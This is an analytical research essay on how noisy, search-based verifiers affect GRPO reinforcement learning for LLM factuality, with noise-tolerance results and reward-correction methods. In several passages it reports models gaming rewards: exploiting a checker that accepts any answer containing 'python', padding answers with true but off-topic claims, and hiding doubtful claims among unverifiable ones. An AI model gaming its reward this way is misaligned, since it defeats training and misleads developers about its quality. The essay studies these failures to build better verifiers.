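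Noise that changes every reward in the group by the same amount cancels out. If a gap in the search index lowers all four rewards by 0.15, the advantages stay the same. If the search fails and returns nothing, every claim is marked unsupported, so F is zero for every answer and the precision term can't distinguish between them. The model then learns nothing about factuality from that prompt, which wastes the prompt but does no direct harm.

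A checker could also flip every reward in a group, turning 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, which reverses the sign of every advantage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. With p = 0.2, the average keeps the correct sign and 60% of its full size.

Other shared errors don't cancel. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models search for evidence and use it to write rubrics, lists of criteria for grading answers. One rubric about preventing strokes rewarded answers for recommending overlapping treatment with warfarin and newer anticoagulants, which conflicts with standard practice. They suggest the search may have returned outdated or barely relevant sources. The mistaken criterion would apply to every answer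 to that prompt, but only answers that repeated the mistake would gain from it. Later versions of the rubric corrected the error.

GRPO compares answers that the checker scores at almost the same time, so a gradual change in search during a training run cancels out of the comparison if it raises or lowers all rewards equally. But a change in which kinds of claims the search can support alters what training encourages. It also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because the average reward can rise when search improves, even if the model stays the same.

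Even with stored evidence, the checker's error rates can drift because the answers of the model being trained change. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, includes an example of a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Pages saved for a reference answer may also become less useful as the trained model starts to mention facts that aren't in that answer.

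### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the results of the tests that checked them. When they reversed all the results for a group, the average score on clean tests stayed within 1 point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points. Performance fell substantially at noise rates of 40% and above.

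The same noise rate did more damage when it affected answers separately. These are the best scores with 10% noise:

| What the noise reversed | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for single answers | 0.864 |
| Single test results | 0.854 |

Three of the four noisy settings had only two training runs each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the pattern fits the analysis above, in which noise interferes most with comparing answers when it differs between them. If the same is true of search, giving every answer in a group the same evidence should help.

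Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They rechecked a mathematics dataset that earlier work had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. After they removed these, training on only wrong answers left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 8 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct ones. With half the answers wrong, accuracy on one benchmark was over 3 points lower. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples in a dataset of database queries, and models trained on the original version were 5 to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

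The papers' titles differ more than their results do, because one researcher can see a loss of 3 points at 50% noise as robustness and another can see it as serious damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used wrong answers that the model often gave. With up to 30% wrong answers, results stayed close to those of clean training in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but they got worse at 50% on graph problems, as Llama did.

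The type of error explains much of the remaining disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt appeared in training, so the errors partly averaged out. A wrong reference answer, however, rewards the same mistake every time. Search-based checkers make both random and repeated errors, because search results vary from run to run and some pages are always missing.

It also matters whether the errors are false positives or false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report a test from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trained models to write code with an expected difference of 0.3 between good and bad answers. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. False positives are especially harmful when the model can learn to cause them. In another study in the survey, a checker that wrongly accepted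 answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. True but off-topic statements cause a similar problem in factuality training, since the model can produce them at will and a search will usually support them.

These noise experiments used mathematics, code and other tasks with known answers. They altered rewards at random, used wrong reference answers or changed the verifier, but none used errors from real retrieval. The two factuality papers trained on real search evidence but didn't vary the search errors to measure their effect. A noise tolerance of 20 or 30% in code generation therefore can't serve as a safe limit for a search-based reward.

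### Correcting for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for a binary reward. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with:

r̂ = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. On average, a good answer then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 and a bad one gets 0, the same as with a correct checker. But the correction requires both error rates, and when they are high, it divides by a small number, which magnifies the noise.

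The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, b. It gives an accepted answer a weight of b and a rejected one a weight of b − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. Good answers then have an average weight of 0 and bad ones −0.7, so on average training pushes the model away from bad answers.

Neither correction works when applied before the usual GRPO formula. Both only shift and rescale the rewards, and the formula undoes this exactly by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore replace the advantages with the corrected values.

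In one test, the researchers set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at either 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. They also tried the forward correction with a real rule-based checker, using a small language model to recheck a sample of the rejected answers and keep a running estimate of the false negative rate. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rule-based reward alone, depending on the model.

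*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors in its experiments lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, and the correction recovered up to 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models.

Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not make up for wrong reference answers, because those errors depended on the question. Search would probably have the same problem, because a single error rate can't describe a backend that almost always confirms facts about famous films but often misses facts about minor actors.

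### Stored, repeated and pooled searches

A training program could save search results under the text of each claim, much as SciHazard does for evaluation, so that identical claims in different answers get the same evidence. This would bring training closer to the case in the second row of the table for the two 20-claim answers.

But any gap in the saved pages affects every pass over the data. A reward based on supported claims penalizes the same true claims each time, and the all-or-nothing reward passes the same false ones. Developers should therefore check a sample of verdicts against new searches during the run, and add pages where evidence is missing.

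Repeating each search would average out some of the random variation, but training already requires many searches. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each. If each answer had about 40 claims, as the trained model's answers on the test sets did, searching once for each claim would take about 640,000 searches, and each repeat would add as many. Repeats would also recover few of the missing pages, because simultaneous Google searches return mostly the same results.

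Pooling two different backends should recover more. Suppose each has the error rates from the earlier example, their errors are independent, and the checker accepts a claim if either backend supports it. It then accepts 99% of true claims, up from 90%, and 9.75% of false ones, up from 5%. With ties split evenly, the answer with 16 true claims scores higher than the one with 17 about 19% of the time, down from 32%.

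The real gain would be smaller if both backends miss the same obscure facts. Pooling also nearly doubles the false positives, which a model may learn to exploit. Pooling makes most sense for claims that the first search leaves inconclusive. The judge should receive both sets of results together to detect contradictions.

### Keeping "inconclusive" apart from "false"

If fact-checkers labeled inconclusive claims separately, a claim would not count as a factual error in training just because the search missed a relevant page. However, it is hard to decide what reward an inconclusive claim should earn.

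Chen, Asai and colleagues tried using the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict as the reward. If the search returned only irrelevant pages, all answers to a prompt got the same reward, so the failure had no effect on training. But the model learned to write true statements that were less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score fell. A model could also earn this reward with false claims that nobody has written about online.

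Leaving inconclusive claims out of the calculation has the same weakness, because an answer could hide its doubtful claims among statements that a search can't check. Partial credit is a possible compromise:

R = (S + cU) / T

Here S is the number of supported claims, U the number of inconclusive ones and T the total. If c equals the share of inconclusive claims that are true, the reward is right on average, apart from errors in the other verdicts. A human audit could estimate c before training. But during training the model might write more false claims that are hard to check, so developers would have to repeat the audit and lower c if necessary. Skipping the update may be safer for a prompt where almost every claim is inconclusive.

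### Simulated search

Simulated search has the same kind of interface as a live search service but answers a model's queries from a stored collection. Mei and colleagues used it for training and evaluation. Their reward is the share of rubric criteria that a judge marks as met by the answer.

To see whether the stored collection gave realistic results, they tested one trained 8B model again with Zhipu, a live web search service:

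| Benchmark | Stored search | Live search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 72.6 | 65.8 | −6.8 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.9 | 31.7 | −8.2 |
| LocalSearchBench | 36.7 | 35.3 | −1.4 |
| GPQA | 54.3 | 54.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0 | 73.8 | −4.2 |
| MMLU | 85.0 | 81.3 | −3.7 |

Mei and colleagues call the results strongly consistent and describe scores on the last three benchmarks as nearly identical, although two of them fell by about 4 points. They attribute the larger drops on ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench to less relevant results from live search. They say the benchmarks kept their order, but DeepResearchBench fell from above LocalSearchBench to below it. They didn't test competing models with live search, so the results don't show whether different models would keep their order. With stored search, the model led its best competitor on ResearchQA by 2.7 points, less than half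 of what it lost with live search.

The comparison also tests the trained model rather than the reward. The model may write worse answers with live search because it finds worse evidence, but that does not show whether a checker with stored evidence would reward the right answers during training. To test the reward, a researcher could score groups of answers from several stages of a run with both stored and live evidence, and count how often the better-scoring answer in a pair changes. Training one model with each reward would then show whether those changes affect what the model learns.
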